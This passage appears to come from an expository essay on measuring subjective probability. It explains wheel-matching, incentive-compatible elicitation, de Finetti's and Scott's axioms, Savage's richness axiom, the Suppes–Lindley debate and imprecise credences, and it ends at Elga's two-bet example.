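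The wheel still works for such people. Suppose someone treats a probability of 0.36 as 0.42, and distorts other probabilities similarly without changing their order. If she applies the same distortion to the council and to the wheel, she will still be indifferent between the two bets when both probabilities are 0.36. Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, identify two conditions that are enough for a closely related method. She must prefer a greater chance of the better prize, and she must rank bets on events as she would rank lotteries with stated probabilities. The second condition is more doubtful, since many people prefer known chances to a bet on something like a council vote.

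### Rewarding people for reporting their credence

The bets can be imaginary. An experimenter who wants careful answers may prefer to pay real money, but it isn't enough to play out the last bet the person chooses. If the woman knows this will happen, she can keep saying she prefers the bet on the bridge until the wheel is almost entirely orange, and then switch.

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak addressed a similar problem with selling prices. In their method, a seller states the lowest price she would accept, and a random draw then sets the price she is offered, so she can't raise the offer by overstating her minimum. In 2009, the economist Edi Karni published a version for credences, in which the draw sets a chance of winning instead of a price.

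In Karni's version, the woman reports a number r. A computer then draws a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If x is at most r, she gets a bet that wins the prize if the council approves the bridge. If x is greater than r, she gets a ticket that wins the same prize with probability x, such as a spin of a wheel whose orange share is x.

Her overall chance of winning has two parts:

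- The draw is at most r with probability r, and she then wins with probability p. This contributes rp.
- If the draw is greater than r, she wins with probability x. Adding up x over all the draws from r to 1 gives (1 − r²)/2.

Her total chance of winning is therefore

rp + (1 − r²)/2

The slope of this expression as r changes is p − r. It is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so her chance of winning is greatest when she reports r = p.

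One can see this without calculus. Suppose her credence is 0.36 and she reports 0.50. If the draw is 0.45, she has to bet on the bridge, although she would rather have the ticket. If she reports 0.20 and the draw is 0.30, she gets the ticket, although she would rather bet on the bridge. A false report matters only if the draw falls between the report and her real credence, and then it leaves her with the worse bet. This argument doesn't depend on how much she values the prize or on whether the draws are equally likely.

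The draw must be independent of the event, because the term rp assumes that her credence in the bridge is the same whether x turns out high or low. If she suspects that the organisers know the council's plans and choose x accordingly, a low draw might be evidence about the vote, and 0.36 may no longer be her best report.

The reward for accuracy is small. One can rewrite her chance of winning as

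(1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2

so an error of r − p costs her half its square. With a credence of 0.36, a truthful report gives her a 0.565 chance of the prize. A lazy report of 0.50 gives her a 0.555 chance, which costs her about ten cents on average if the prize is $10. A person who knew this might reasonably decide that it wasn't worth thinking hard about the difference between 0.36 and 0.40.

Hao and Houser also tested a version with a clock, which Karni had proposed. The computer draws x in secret, and a number on the screen rises from zero. If the woman stops the clock before it reaches x, she gets the ticket that wins with probability x. If the clock reaches x first, her prize depends on the bridge. Her best plan is to stop the clock when the number reaches her credence. More people followed the best plan with the clock than when they had to state a number, but the experimenter learns less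 from the clock. If it reaches x first, the experimenter learns only that the woman wasn't yet ready to stop it. For someone with a credence of 0.36, this happens in 36 per cent of trials.

Karni's method belongs to a wider family in which the reward is a better chance of a prize. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, describe the general principle, which makes it possible to get honest reports without knowing a person's attitude to risk. Harrison and colleagues apply it to the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a person more the closer her report is to what happened. If she reports a probability of r, she gets 1 − (1 − r)² of the maximum payment when the event happens and 1 − r² of it when it doesn't.

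When the payment is in dollars, a risk-averse person will shift her report towards 0.5, where she gets the same amount either way. In one example from Harrison and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.30 reports 0.34. They instead use the score as the probability of winning $50. A report of 0.30 then gives her a 51 per cent chance if the event happens and a 91 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91, or 0.79, and any other report would make it lower. In their experiment, rewarding people with chances instead of dollars moved their reports in the predicted direction.

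### When the event changes what the prize is worth

All of these methods assume that the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens, which is often false. For example, a man might have a credence of 0.2 that he will lose his job this year. He will have $10,000 if he keeps it and $2,500 if he loses it, and he values his wealth at its square root. A small cash prize is then worth twice as much to him if he loses his job.

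Call the value of the prize 1 if he keeps his job and 2 if he loses it. A bet on losing his job is worth 2p to him, because he wins only in the case in which the money is worth more. A bet on the wheel wins with probability s in both cases, so it is worth

s × [2p + (1 − p)] = s(1 + p)

He is indifferent when s = 2p/(1 + p). If p = 0.2, then s = 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. An interviewer who took 0.33 as his degree of belief would conclude that he was much more worried about his job than he is.

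The match can also be lower than the credence. If the prize were worth half as much when the event happened, someone with a credence of 0.2 would match the event to 0.11 of the wheel. In the extreme case, a woman who doesn't care what happens to her estate would match her own death this year to no sectors, since she couldn't enjoy the winnings.

Making the prize smaller doesn't help, because even a dollar is worth twice as much to the man if he loses his job. Checking that his answers add up won't reveal the error either. A bet on keeping his job is worth 1 − p, so he will match it to (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the wheel, or 0.67. The two matches add up to 1, as they should, even though both are wrong. A better check is to repeat the matching with a different kind of prize. If the share changes, the value to him of at least one of the prizes must depend on whether he keeps his job.

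The no-stakes condition rules out such cases. It requires that the person's wealth not depend on the event, apart from what she wins in the measurement. Hao and Houser attribute it to the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, who published it in 1988. Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed procedures for cases in which the condition fails, but Hao and Houser knew of no evidence on how much such failures matter in practice. For many events they probably matter little. The woman's wealth won't depend on the bridge unless, for example, she owns land beside the river. But people are often asked about events because a lot depends on them. A sales manager whose bonus depends on next year's sales is in much the same position as the man who may lose his job.

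The calculation also assumed that the wheel was independent of the event, so that the man was as likely to win on orange if he lost his job as if he kept it. Suppose he thought orange could come up only if he kept his job. The prize would then always have its lower value when he won on the wheel, and he would need an orange share of 0.4 to match the bet on losing his job. If he thought orange would come up exactly when he lost his job, a share of 0.2 would be enough. If the prize has the same value whether or not he loses his job, a single match requires only that he think the sectors equally likely. Since it is hard to be sure that the prize's value stays the same, the interviewer should use a wheel that the man thinks is unconnected to the event.

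A bet can also change how likely the event is. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a person's credence in something can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. For example, a student might have a credence of 0.5 that she will finish an essay by Friday. If she stood to win $100 by finishing, she might work harder, and her credence might be 0.7. She would then match the essay to 70 sectors out of 100. This correctly measures her credence given the bet, but the interviewer wanted her credence without it. The verbal version of the procedure is safer here, because comparing the essay with the wheel gives her no new reason to finish it.

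### A person who doesn't want the prize

In 2007, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences. He may think rain very likely and a rail strike very unlikely, but he doesn't care whether he wins $100. In the formula (p − s)(a − b), a and b are equal for him, so the difference between the bets is zero and he is indifferent between them whatever the orange share is. An interviewer who stopped as soon as the monk was indifferent would record the share the wheel started with.

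An experimenter can easily detect that someone has no preferences by first asking whether he would rather have the $100 than nothing, but offering him more bets won't reveal his beliefs. He could still judge rain more likely than the wheel stopping on one of 10 sectors, and say so if asked which is more likely, but he has no particular reason to answer truthfully, or at all.

Savage defined one event as more likely than another for a person if she would rather have a prize depend on it. Under this definition, the monk finds no event more likely than any other, which contradicts the description of him as having beliefs of different strengths. Neth distinguishes this view from the view that beliefs exist independently of preferences and choices only help us measure them. The monk is a serious objection to Savage's definition but hardly one to using bets as a measurement, since a belief can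 exist even when one way of measuring it fails.

Interviewers are more likely to meet people who want the prize only a little. An extra $100 is worth almost nothing to a billionaire, so choosing the wrong bet makes almost no difference to her, and she may say she is indifferent between the bets while the orange share is still far from her credence. A larger prize, or one she can't easily buy, gives her a reason to keep choosing.

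## Why the matched numbers obey the rules of probability

Suppose the woman who matched approval of the bridge to 36 of the wheel's 100 sectors also matches rejection to 44. The council can't do both this year, so if her credences are additive, she should match "approves or rejects" to 80 sectors, which leaves 20 for a postponement. But the matching procedure doesn't guarantee that she will. The numbers given to the sectors depend on the assumption that her credences are additive, so using those numbers to show additivity would be circular. De Finetti avoided this circularity by starting from conditions on comparative judgements, which involve no numbers.

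### De Finetti's four conditions

Write A ≽ B if the person finds A at least as likely as B, A ≻ B if she finds A more likely, and A ∼ B if she finds them exactly as likely. A ∪ B is the event that A or B happens, ∅ is the impossible event and S is the certain one. In the version that Suppes (1974) gives in *The Measurement of Belief*, the conditions are:

1. She can compare any two events, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and her comparisons are transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
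2. If C can't happen together with A or together with B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C.
3. No event is less likely than the impossible one: A ≽ ∅.
4. The certain event is more likely than the impossible one: S ≻ ∅.

The second condition is qualitative additivity. If she thinks rejection is more likely than approval, she must also think "rejection or postponement" is more likely than "approval or postponement", because postponement adds the same possibility to each. Conversely, when comparing two events that overlap, she can ignore the part they share and compare only the rest. So if A is at least as likely as B, then "not B" is at least as likely as "not A".

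The third and fourth conditions are hard to dispute. The first is more demanding than it looks because it requires her to compare the likelihood of any two events, even a bridge collapse in her town and an earthquake in Chile. Many people violate qualitative additivity in bets that Daniel Ellsberg devised, even though the condition seems obvious.

### The proof that matches add up

Let A and B be events that can't both happen, and let C and D be sets of sectors with no sector in common. The key lemma is that if A ∼ C and B ∼ D, then A ∪ B ∼ C ∪ D.

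In the example, A is approval, B is rejection, C is a set of 36 sectors and D is a set of 44 others. Qualitative additivity doesn't allow us to add D to both sides of A ∼ C, because the pointer might stop in D in a year when the council approves the bridge. The proof therefore adds D in two pieces, D∖A (D happens without A) and A ∩ D (both happen).

1. Start with A ∼ C and add D∖A to both sides. It overlaps neither, so A ∪ D ∼ C ∪ (D∖A).
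2. Start with B ∼ D and add A∖D to both sides. It overlaps neither, so B ∪ (A∖D) ∼ A ∪ D.
3. Both results involve A ∪ D, so by transitivity B ∪ (A∖D) ∼ C ∪ (D∖A). Add A ∩ D to both sides. The left becomes A ∪ B and the right becomes C ∪ D.

So she must match "approves or rejects" to 80 sectors. If she matches it to 75, she has broken one of the conditions, and an interviewer could take her through the three steps to find out where. The proof assumes that she can judge compound events, such as the pointer stopping in one of the 44 sectors and the council not approving the bridge, but it doesn't assume that the wheel is independent of the council.

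The lemma also shows that she must find every sector more likely than the impossible event. If she didn't find one sector more likely, she wouldn't find any of them more likely, since she finds them all equally likely. Combining them would then make the whole wheel no more likely than the impossible event, which contradicts the fourth condition. A larger number of sectors is therefore always more likely than a smaller one, and no event can match two different numbers.

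Two exclusive events cannot match more sectors in total than the wheel has. Suppose she matched approval to 60 of the wheel's 100 sectors and rejection to 50. "Not rejected" would then match the other 50, fewer than approval's 60, even though it includes approval.

The certain event matches the whole wheel, so it gets the number 1, and no event gets less than 0. So the matched numbers obey all three probability axioms for any events that match a whole number of sectors exactly.

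### A ranking that no probabilities fit

De Finetti conjectured that his conditions would be enough even without a wheel. If a person ranks all the events that a finite number of outcomes can form, and the ranking satisfies the four conditions, some set of probabilities should fit it. This is true for up to four outcomes, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five, which van Eijck and Renne (2014) present in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*. Number the outcomes from 1 to 5, and write {1, 3} for the event that outcome 1 or outcome 3 occurs. The person makes these four comparisons:

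| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

Suppose some probabilities p₁ to p₅ fitted these comparisons. Each event on the left would be less probable than the event beside it, so the left column would have a lower total than the right. But outcomes 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each column, and outcomes 2 and 5 appear once in each. Both totals are 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, so no probabilities fit.

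We still need to show that a complete ranking can contain these comparisons without breaking de Finetti's conditions. Suppose the outcomes have weights of 5, 8, 14, 18 and 25, and we rank all 32 events by total weight. This ranking obeys the conditions because dividing the weights by their sum, 70, turns them into probabilities. It also agrees with the first three comparisons, where the total weights are 18 against 19, 22 against 23, and 30 against 32.

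The fourth comparison is the wrong way round, since {1, 3, 4} weighs 37 and {2, 5} weighs 33. But no event has a weight between 33 and 37, so we can swap these two events without changing the rest of the order. The swap also preserves qualitative additivity, because the two events share no outcomes and together contain all five, so no outcome can be added to both or removed from both.

*Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures* (Slinko, 2007) treats comparisons as gambles, which makes the problem with the ranking easier to see. Someone who finds {1, 3} more likely than {4} should be glad to exchange a $1 ticket on {4} for a $1 ticket on {1, 3}. The exchange gains her a dollar if outcome 1 or 3 occurs and costs her a dollar if outcome 4 occurs. She should be glad to make similar exchanges based on her other three comparisons. But if she makes all four, the gains and losses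 cancel in every outcome, leaving her where she started even though she considered each exchange an improvement. If she paid a cent for each exchange, she would be certain to lose four cents.

De Finetti's conditions miss this because they cover only some combinations of gambles. In Slinko's version, a person who accepts two gambles must also accept their sum, provided the sum never pays or costs more than one dollar. Any two of these four exchanges together pay or cost two dollars in some outcome, so the rule never applies to them.

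### Scott's stronger condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, which the logician Dana Scott put into a simpler form in 1964. Take two equally long lists of events, chosen so that the same number of events on each list will happen whatever the outcome. Suppose that, for every pair before the last, she finds the event on the first list at least as likely as its partner on the second. Scott's condition is that she must then find the last event on the second list at least as likely as the last event on the first.

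The two columns of the table are lists of this kind. She finds each of the first three events on the right more likely than the event beside it on the left. Scott's condition therefore requires her to find {1, 3, 4} at least as likely as {2, 5}, but she finds it less likely.

If Scott's condition replaces qualitative additivity, any ranking of a finite number of events that meets the conditions fits at least one set of probabilities. Scott's condition is an infinite series of conditions, one for each length of list. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) prove in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* that no finite list of axioms for comparisons can replace it without a more powerful rule of proof. For a given number of outcomes, however, checking a ranking is a finite task. Slinko reports that if a ranking of n outcomes without ties fits no probabilities,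 some group of at most n + 1 different comparisons is enough to show this.

Finding that group can still take a lot of work. Suppes recalls that the number of possible comparisons became impressively large in his unpublished experiments with only ten outcomes. Ten outcomes form 1,024 events, which make more than half a million pairs to compare.

Scott's condition also leaves the scale problem unsolved. The ranking of the three-runner race satisfies it, and many different probabilities fit that ranking.

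### How finer events close the gap

A pair of coins can show that no probabilities fit the five-outcome ranking, without using Scott's condition. The idea comes from a rule of proof that lets one reason as if every event could be split into two equally likely halves. Ibeling and colleagues trace the rule to John Burgess and, before him, to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg.

Suppose the person tosses two coins and judges that they split each of the five outcomes into four equally likely quarters, such as "outcome 1 with two heads" and "outcome 1 with heads then tails". If she finds {4} less likely than {1, 3}, she must also find a quarter of {4} less likely than the same quarter of {1, 3}. Now use a different result of the coins for each comparison:

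| Coins | Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|---|
| HH | {4} | {1, 3} |
| HT | {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| TH | {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| TT | {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

The rows can't overlap, because the coins can land in only one way. The key lemma also holds for "less likely", by the same three steps, so she must find the whole left side less likely than the whole right side. But each side contains two quarters of each of outcomes 1, 3 and 4, and one quarter of each of outcomes 2 and 5, so by the lemma she must also find the two sides equally likely. She must therefore give up one of her original comparisons or her judgement about the coins.

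A richness axiom guarantees that there are always enough fine-grained events for arguments of this kind. In Savage's version, if a person finds X more likely than Z, then everything that could happen can be divided into a finite number of parts, each so unlikely that she still finds X more likely than Z combined with that part.

Savage defended this axiom by arguing that if you find X more likely than Z, however slightly, you could toss a coin enough times that you would still find X more likely than "Z, or this particular sequence of heads and tails". Neth points out that the coin doesn't have to be fair. If it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which has a probability of less than 0.00003.

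This axiom and de Finetti's conditions imply that, for every number n, the possibilities can be divided into n equally likely events. So Savage derives the equal sectors that the wheel's advocates assume. But his axiom requires infinitely many possibilities. If there were finitely many, some event would be the least likely of those she finds more likely than ∅, and the possibilities couldn't be divided into parts all less likely than that event. A wheel with a fixed number of sectors therefore can't satisfy the axiom, although a coin that she can toss as often as she likes can.

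DeGroot and Lindley assume the scale directly, in effect using a wheel whose sectors can be any size. In DeGroot's version, the person imagines a number chosen between 0 and 1 that she considers equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same length. Her probability for an event is the length x for which she considers the event more likely than the number falling in any shorter interval, and less likely than the number falling in any longer one. Lindley's version uses a random point in a unit square, with areas in place of lengths.

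With Savage's equal parts, one approaches the same number in steps. Let k(X, n) be the largest number of parts, out of n, that she finds together no more likely than X. For example, if X is at least as likely as 6 parts out of 10 but less likely than 7, then k(X, 10) = 6. With 100 parts she might reach 62, and with 1,000 parts 624, which gives 0.6, 0.62 and 0.624. The probability of X is the number that these fractions approach:

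p(X) = lim k(X, n)/n, as n grows without limit

Neth compares this to measuring the area of a figure by counting the squares it covers on finer and finer grids.

The limit also makes additivity exact for events that never match a whole number of parts. If X and Y can't both happen, k(X ∪ Y, n) is either k(X, n) + k(Y, n) or one more than that, because the two leftovers, each smaller than one part, may add up to a whole part. The difference is at most 1/n of the scale, so it disappears in the limit. Suppes proved a separate theorem for finite devices, where the difference remains.

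All of this concerns a finite number of exclusive events. Whether additivity should extend to an infinite series of them is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Neth shows that a further continuity condition would secure the extension, but no wheel with a finite number of sectors requires the extension.

### Probabilities without expected utility

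Savage defined comparative judgements by preferences between bets, and his axioms for those preferences imply that the person maximises expected utility. Neth proves that the probabilities don't depend on this. His theorem uses only the simplest bets, which pay a better prize if an event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. Its conditions are:

- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on what the two prizes are.
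- There are at least two prizes between which she is not indifferent.
- She can rank all bets with the same two prizes, and the ranking is transitive.
- She never prefers a bet to getting the better prize for certain, or the worse prize for certain to a bet.
- If she would rather bet on X than on Y, she still would when the better prize is also paid on some further event that overlaps neither.
- Savage's richness axiom holds.

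The first five conditions hold if and only if her comparative judgements satisfy de Finetti's four conditions. If the sixth also holds, exactly one set of probabilities fits her judgements.

These conditions put no restrictions on how she chooses between more complicated gambles. She may have the preferences in Allais's example, and may be unable to say whether she would rather be a doctor or a rock star. She may even choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, most people preferred the second of these lotteries:

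| Lottery | Chances |
|---|---|
| First | 5% of $12, 5% of $14, 90% of $96 |
| Second | 10% of $12, 5% of $90, 85% of $96 |

The first gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching $14 or $96, so choosing the second is a mistake.

Neth adds that the older theorems make it hard for decision theory to give useful advice. If we can find a person's probabilities only by assuming that she already maximises expected utility, there is no point in advising her to do so. His theorem lets an adviser measure her probabilities with simple bets and then use them to advise her on a complicated choice.

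The remaining assumptions are substantial. The person must be able to compare every pair of events. Someone who enjoys gambling may prefer a bet to a certain prize, which breaks the fourth condition. The fifth is qualitative additivity in the form of bets, so the theorem can't persuade anyone who rejects that rule. Neth acknowledges that the proof relies mostly on the richness axiom. This axiom requires fine distinctions between events, whereas Ramsey's method required them between prizes. For measuring belief this seems a good trade-off, since a coin can supply the events and nothing comparable supplies the prizes.

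### Suppes's objection to the coin

In February 1974, Suppes told a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society that rationality does not require people to add a coin to their world. He distinguished rationality axioms, such as transitivity, which govern how a person's judgements should fit together, from structure axioms, such as Savage's richness axiom, which require certain things to exist. A person may fail to satisfy Savage's axiom because there are too few events in their world, without having made any mistake.

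Suppes offered a test for telling axioms of rationality from structural axioms. If an axiom of rationality holds for a set of possibilities, it should still hold after some of them are removed. Transitivity passes, because when a candidate drops out of an election, your ranking of the others should still be transitive. The richness axiom fails, because removing the coin removes the fine events it requires. By the same test, the existence of a wheel with 100 equal sectors is also a structural assumption.

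Suppes gave the example of a patient deciding whether to follow a surgeon's advice to have a major operation. The operation might kill him, but without it he will go on suffering from the disease. Suppes thought that imagining long sequences of coin tosses was very unlikely to help the patient decide rationally. He argued that people usually face a few options and a few relevant events, and that a theory of rationality should deal with those as they are.

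Lindley replied at the same meeting that he could construct a standard of uncertainty "with no more difficulty than that of making a standard of measurement". He said that the uniform random point was part of his world and that he was sure it was part of everyone else's. Its existence would serve the same purpose as Savage's axiom. He had also found the idea useful in managerial problems in medicine. Another statistician, J. M. Dickey, thought that imagining different choices could help even the patient, who might not realise how much fear or wishful thinking was shaping his beliefs.

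Cedric Smith, of the Galton Laboratory, compared the coin to the ideal reversible heat engines that physicists use to define absolute temperature. Nobody uses such an engine to take a temperature. People use ordinary thermometers, and the theory justifies this. In the same way, Savage's construction could justify a numerical scale of belief even if nobody ever tossed the coin.

Suppes answered that Smith had chosen the wrong comparison. He thought axioms for probability correspond not to the theory of the heat engine but to the measurement of mass or temperature, which needs a theory of approximation and error. He found it incongruous to accept approximate measurement for physical quantities and still look for axioms that made beliefs exact. His written reply to Lindley discussed what psychologists should teach but not the standard of uncertainty, though he told another speaker that he hoped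 people might one day know a set of standard events as well as they know standard weights.

That hope brings him close to Lindley on the practical question. Suppes seems right about rationality. Lindley and Smith showed that a standard is available and needn't be present at every measurement, but neither showed that a person who ignores it is reasoning badly. Neth also treats richness as a condition for measuring beliefs precisely rather than a requirement of reason. Scott's condition, however, passes Suppes's test. So a rational person's ranking arguably must fit at least one set of probabilities, but whether it fits only one depends on what else she can compare.

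The Dutch book argument supports additivity without using a coin or a wheel. Suppose the woman will buy or sell tickets that each pay $1 if they win, at 36 cents for approval, 44 cents for rejection and 75 cents for "approves or rejects". A bookmaker sells her the first two for 80 cents and buys the third from her for 75. Whatever the council does, the payments on the tickets cancel, and she loses five cents. If her third price were above 80 cents, he would make the opposite trades, so only additive prices protect her from a sure loss. But the argument applies to prices, and we need a reason to think that they equal her credences. The risk-averse woman of the previous section had additive credences, but she would give up a certain $100 for $53.92 if she sold both of her $100 bets at the prices she set.

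## How closely a belief can be measured when the event has no symmetry

Someone who finds the six faces of a die equally likely can work out her credence in an even number by counting three faces out of six. She can't do this for a war, a diagnosis or a scientific hypothesis, which don't divide into equally likely cases. She can still compare the event with a sector of a wheel, but only her judgement connects the two. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, describe the human mind as the measuring instrument for such events, much as a ruler is for length.

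The psychologist Amos Tversky had given a reason to worry about this in 1974, in the published discussion of his own paper and Suppes's. We can check a judgement of a building's height by measuring the building, but there is no generally accepted model for computing the probability of a war or of a defendant's guilt, so we have to rely on the judgement itself.

### Suppes's finite standard

Suppose a diplomat is considering whether two neighbouring countries will go to war within five years, and she has a wheel with 20 equal sectors. A wheel with a fixed number of sectors can't satisfy Savage's richness axiom, but Suppes proved that it can still measure any belief approximately. His theorem keeps de Finetti's four conditions for all events and adds two requirements for the wheel:

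- Every sector is more likely than the impossible event.
- If one set of sectors is at least as likely as another, she can make the two exactly equal in likelihood by adding sectors to the less likely set (or none, if they are equal already).

Together these conditions make the sectors equally likely. For example, a wheel with two quarter sectors and one half sector doesn't qualify. The half and one quarter have a combined probability of 3/4, but if she starts with the two quarters and adds sectors, she can only get 1/2 or 1.

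An event exactly as likely as m of the n sectors still has probability m/n. If it is more likely than m sectors but less likely than m + 1, it has a lower probability of m/n and an upper probability of (m + 1)/n. The two never differ by more than 1/n. If the diplomat finds war more likely than 6 of the 20 sectors but less likely than 7, her lower probability for war is 0.30 and her upper probability is 0.35. For peace, they are 0.65 and 0.70.

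Lower and upper probabilities satisfy a looser kind of additivity. Suppose she places war this year between 2 and 3 sectors, and war in one of the following four years between 4 and 5. War at some point in the five years must then lie between 6 and 8 sectors, and it does. If she had placed it between 8 and 9, she would have broken one of de Finetti's conditions.

The wheel can also fail to separate two events that she ranks. For example, she may think a war is more likely than a drought and still place both between 6 and 7 sectors.

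Suppes wanted to address the unease people feel when an interviewer keeps asking for the next decimal, for example whether their credence is 0.32 or 0.33. He replied that a finite standard gives exact lower and upper probabilities, so "further questions about precision are mistaken".

This works only as long as nobody uses a finer wheel. The theorem assumes that the diplomat can compare any two events, so with a wheel of 100 equal sectors she could place the probability of war between that of 32 sectors and that of 33, for example. The range from 0.30 to 0.35 came from the coarseness of the first wheel, and she could have been more precise. Suppes could answer that nothing obliges her to use a finer wheel, but it still wouldn't be a mistake to ask about 0.32.

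### Beliefs that a question helps to create

Suppes had a better reason for refusing to add another decimal place. He thought that people construct a belief in response to a question, rather than retrieving one stored in memory in a fixed form, and that a slightly different question may lead them to construct a different belief. He compared this with Frederic Bartlett's account of memory, in which people mostly reconstruct the past and retrieve very little of it intact. He also compared beliefs to leaves on a tree, which "tremble and move under even a minor current of information".

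Suppes thought that people often know little more about their beliefs than whether an event is certain, more likely than not, as likely as not, less likely than not, or impossible. A wheel with two equal sectors would be enough to measure that.

In the discussion, A. D. Lovie, of the University of Liverpool, mentioned experiments from 1971 in which the units people used to express their probabilities affected the probabilities they gave. One would expect this if people construct their beliefs as they answer, but it could also happen if they have fixed beliefs and make errors in reporting them. Lindley and colleagues assume that a person has, in some sense, "true" probabilities that obey the axioms, and that asking her for them distorts them. If she does, an average of her answers may be a better estimate of her true probability than any single answer, whereas if Suppes is right, the average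 only summarises what she said.

### Why a belief may have a range

A range can come from a coarse scale, as it does in Suppes's theorem. The diplomat has definite opinions about 6 sectors and about 7, and a wheel with more sectors would narrow the range between them.

Imprecision can also come from unsteady judgement. A person might match war to 30 of a wheel's 100 sectors on Monday and, with no fresh news, to 36 on Thursday. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, further reflection is unlikely to move anyone's credence that a coin will land heads far from 0.5, but different ways of thinking about a thumb-tack could lead to very different credences that it will land on its head. Averaging repeated answers helps less than averaging repeated measurements of a plank, because people remember their earlier answers, so the errors aren't independent.

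Or she may be unable to make the comparison. Suppose she finds war more likely than 25 sectors out of 100 and less likely than 40. For any number in between, she doesn't find war more likely, less likely or exactly as likely. She then fails de Finetti's first condition, that she can compare any two events. A finer wheel won't help, and neither will a second interview unless she learns something or thinks of a new argument in the meantime.

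When she says at 30 sectors that she can't choose between the war and the wheel, the interviewer doesn't yet know whether she has found a tie. He can test this by adding a sector. If war were exactly as likely as 30 sectors, 31 sectors would be more likely than war. So if she still can't choose at 31, either 30 wasn't a tie or she hasn't taken in the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the general principle that a small improvement to one side breaks a tie but may make no difference if a person can't compare the two sides.

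One sector in a hundred is a small difference, and someone with a real tie at 30 might hesitate at 31, so it is safer to add several. The wheel is clearly more likely to stop on one of 38 sectors than on one of 30, so if the diplomat still has no opinion at 38, she didn't have a tie at 30. The interviewer should ask both questions in the same sitting, in case her judgement changes between them.

Without this test, the matching procedure can produce a number that depends on where the interviewer starts. Suppose he halves the range with each question. At 50 sectors she prefers the wheel, and at 25 she prefers the bet on war. At 37 she says she doesn't mind, so he writes down 0.37. If he had started at 30, she would also have said she didn't mind, and he would have written down 0.30. He should instead look for both ends of the range, by enlarging a small orange sector until she stops preferring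 the bet on war, then shrinking a large one until she stops preferring the wheel.

He could also insist that she choose, and treat her pick as the one she finds more likely. But if she picks the wheel at 30 sectors and war at 36, her choices don't fit any single credence, and perhaps neither reflects an opinion she holds.

The ends of the range may be blurred. She can be sure that she has no opinion at 32 sectors but unsure whether she has one at 26. Rabinowicz, in *From values to probabilities*, treats the first condition as incommensurability and the second as vagueness.

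### Credences without a single number

One can describe the diplomat's beliefs by the set of all probability assignments that agree with the comparisons she does make. The lowest probability of war in this set, 0.25, is her lower probability, and the highest, 0.40, is her upper probability. Philosophers call such a state of mind an imprecise credence. Suppes's theorem also has a lower and an upper probability, but the gap between the diplomat's two numbers comes from the comparisons she can't make.

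The idea that some probabilities have no number goes back at least to Keynes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he denied in 1921 that practical judgement could give a number to every argument. Koopman defined lower and upper probabilities in 1940, but according to Suppes he used them only as a technical step towards ordinary probabilities. Cedric Smith and I. J. Good studied them for their own sake in the early 1960s. In *On Uncertainty* (1998), Weatherson treats having precise degrees of belief as equivalent to having completely ordered ones, and denies that people ought to have either.

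Later writers argued that having a precise credence can be a mistake, however good one is at introspection. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, illustrates the idea before attacking it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to see what could make 54 per cent right and 18 per cent wrong, and being able to think faster wouldn't help. The statistician Peter Walley held that beliefs should be indeterminate when evidence is scarce. The philosopher James Joyce likewise called imprecise credences the proper response to unspecific evidence.

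Joyce holds that a coin known to be fair deserves a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, while a coin of wholly unknown bias deserves the range from 0 to 1. A single matching probability leaves out the weight of evidence, and the width of a range is an unreliable guide to it. If one good witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally good one says that it favours tails, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

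The widest range, from 0 to 1, also has a defect called inertia, which means that evidence may not change it. Suppose either 90% or 10% of the balls in an urn are red, and someone draws a red one. This multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by nine, so a credence of 0.1 becomes 0.5 and a credence of 0.9 becomes about 0.99. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore moves up and gets narrower. A range from 0 to 1 stays the same, because every credence after the draw comes from some credence before it. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes people with such credences as "stuck". Walley accepted this result for complete ignorance, but pointed out that ranges slightly narrower than 0 to 1 can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The diplomat's range, from 0.25 to 0.40, doesn't have this defect.

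### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have no imprecise credences. In his example, someone offers you Bet A on an event and, right after you decide on it, Bet B on the same event. You know about both bets in advance, your opinion about the event won't change between them, and you care only about the money.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
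| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

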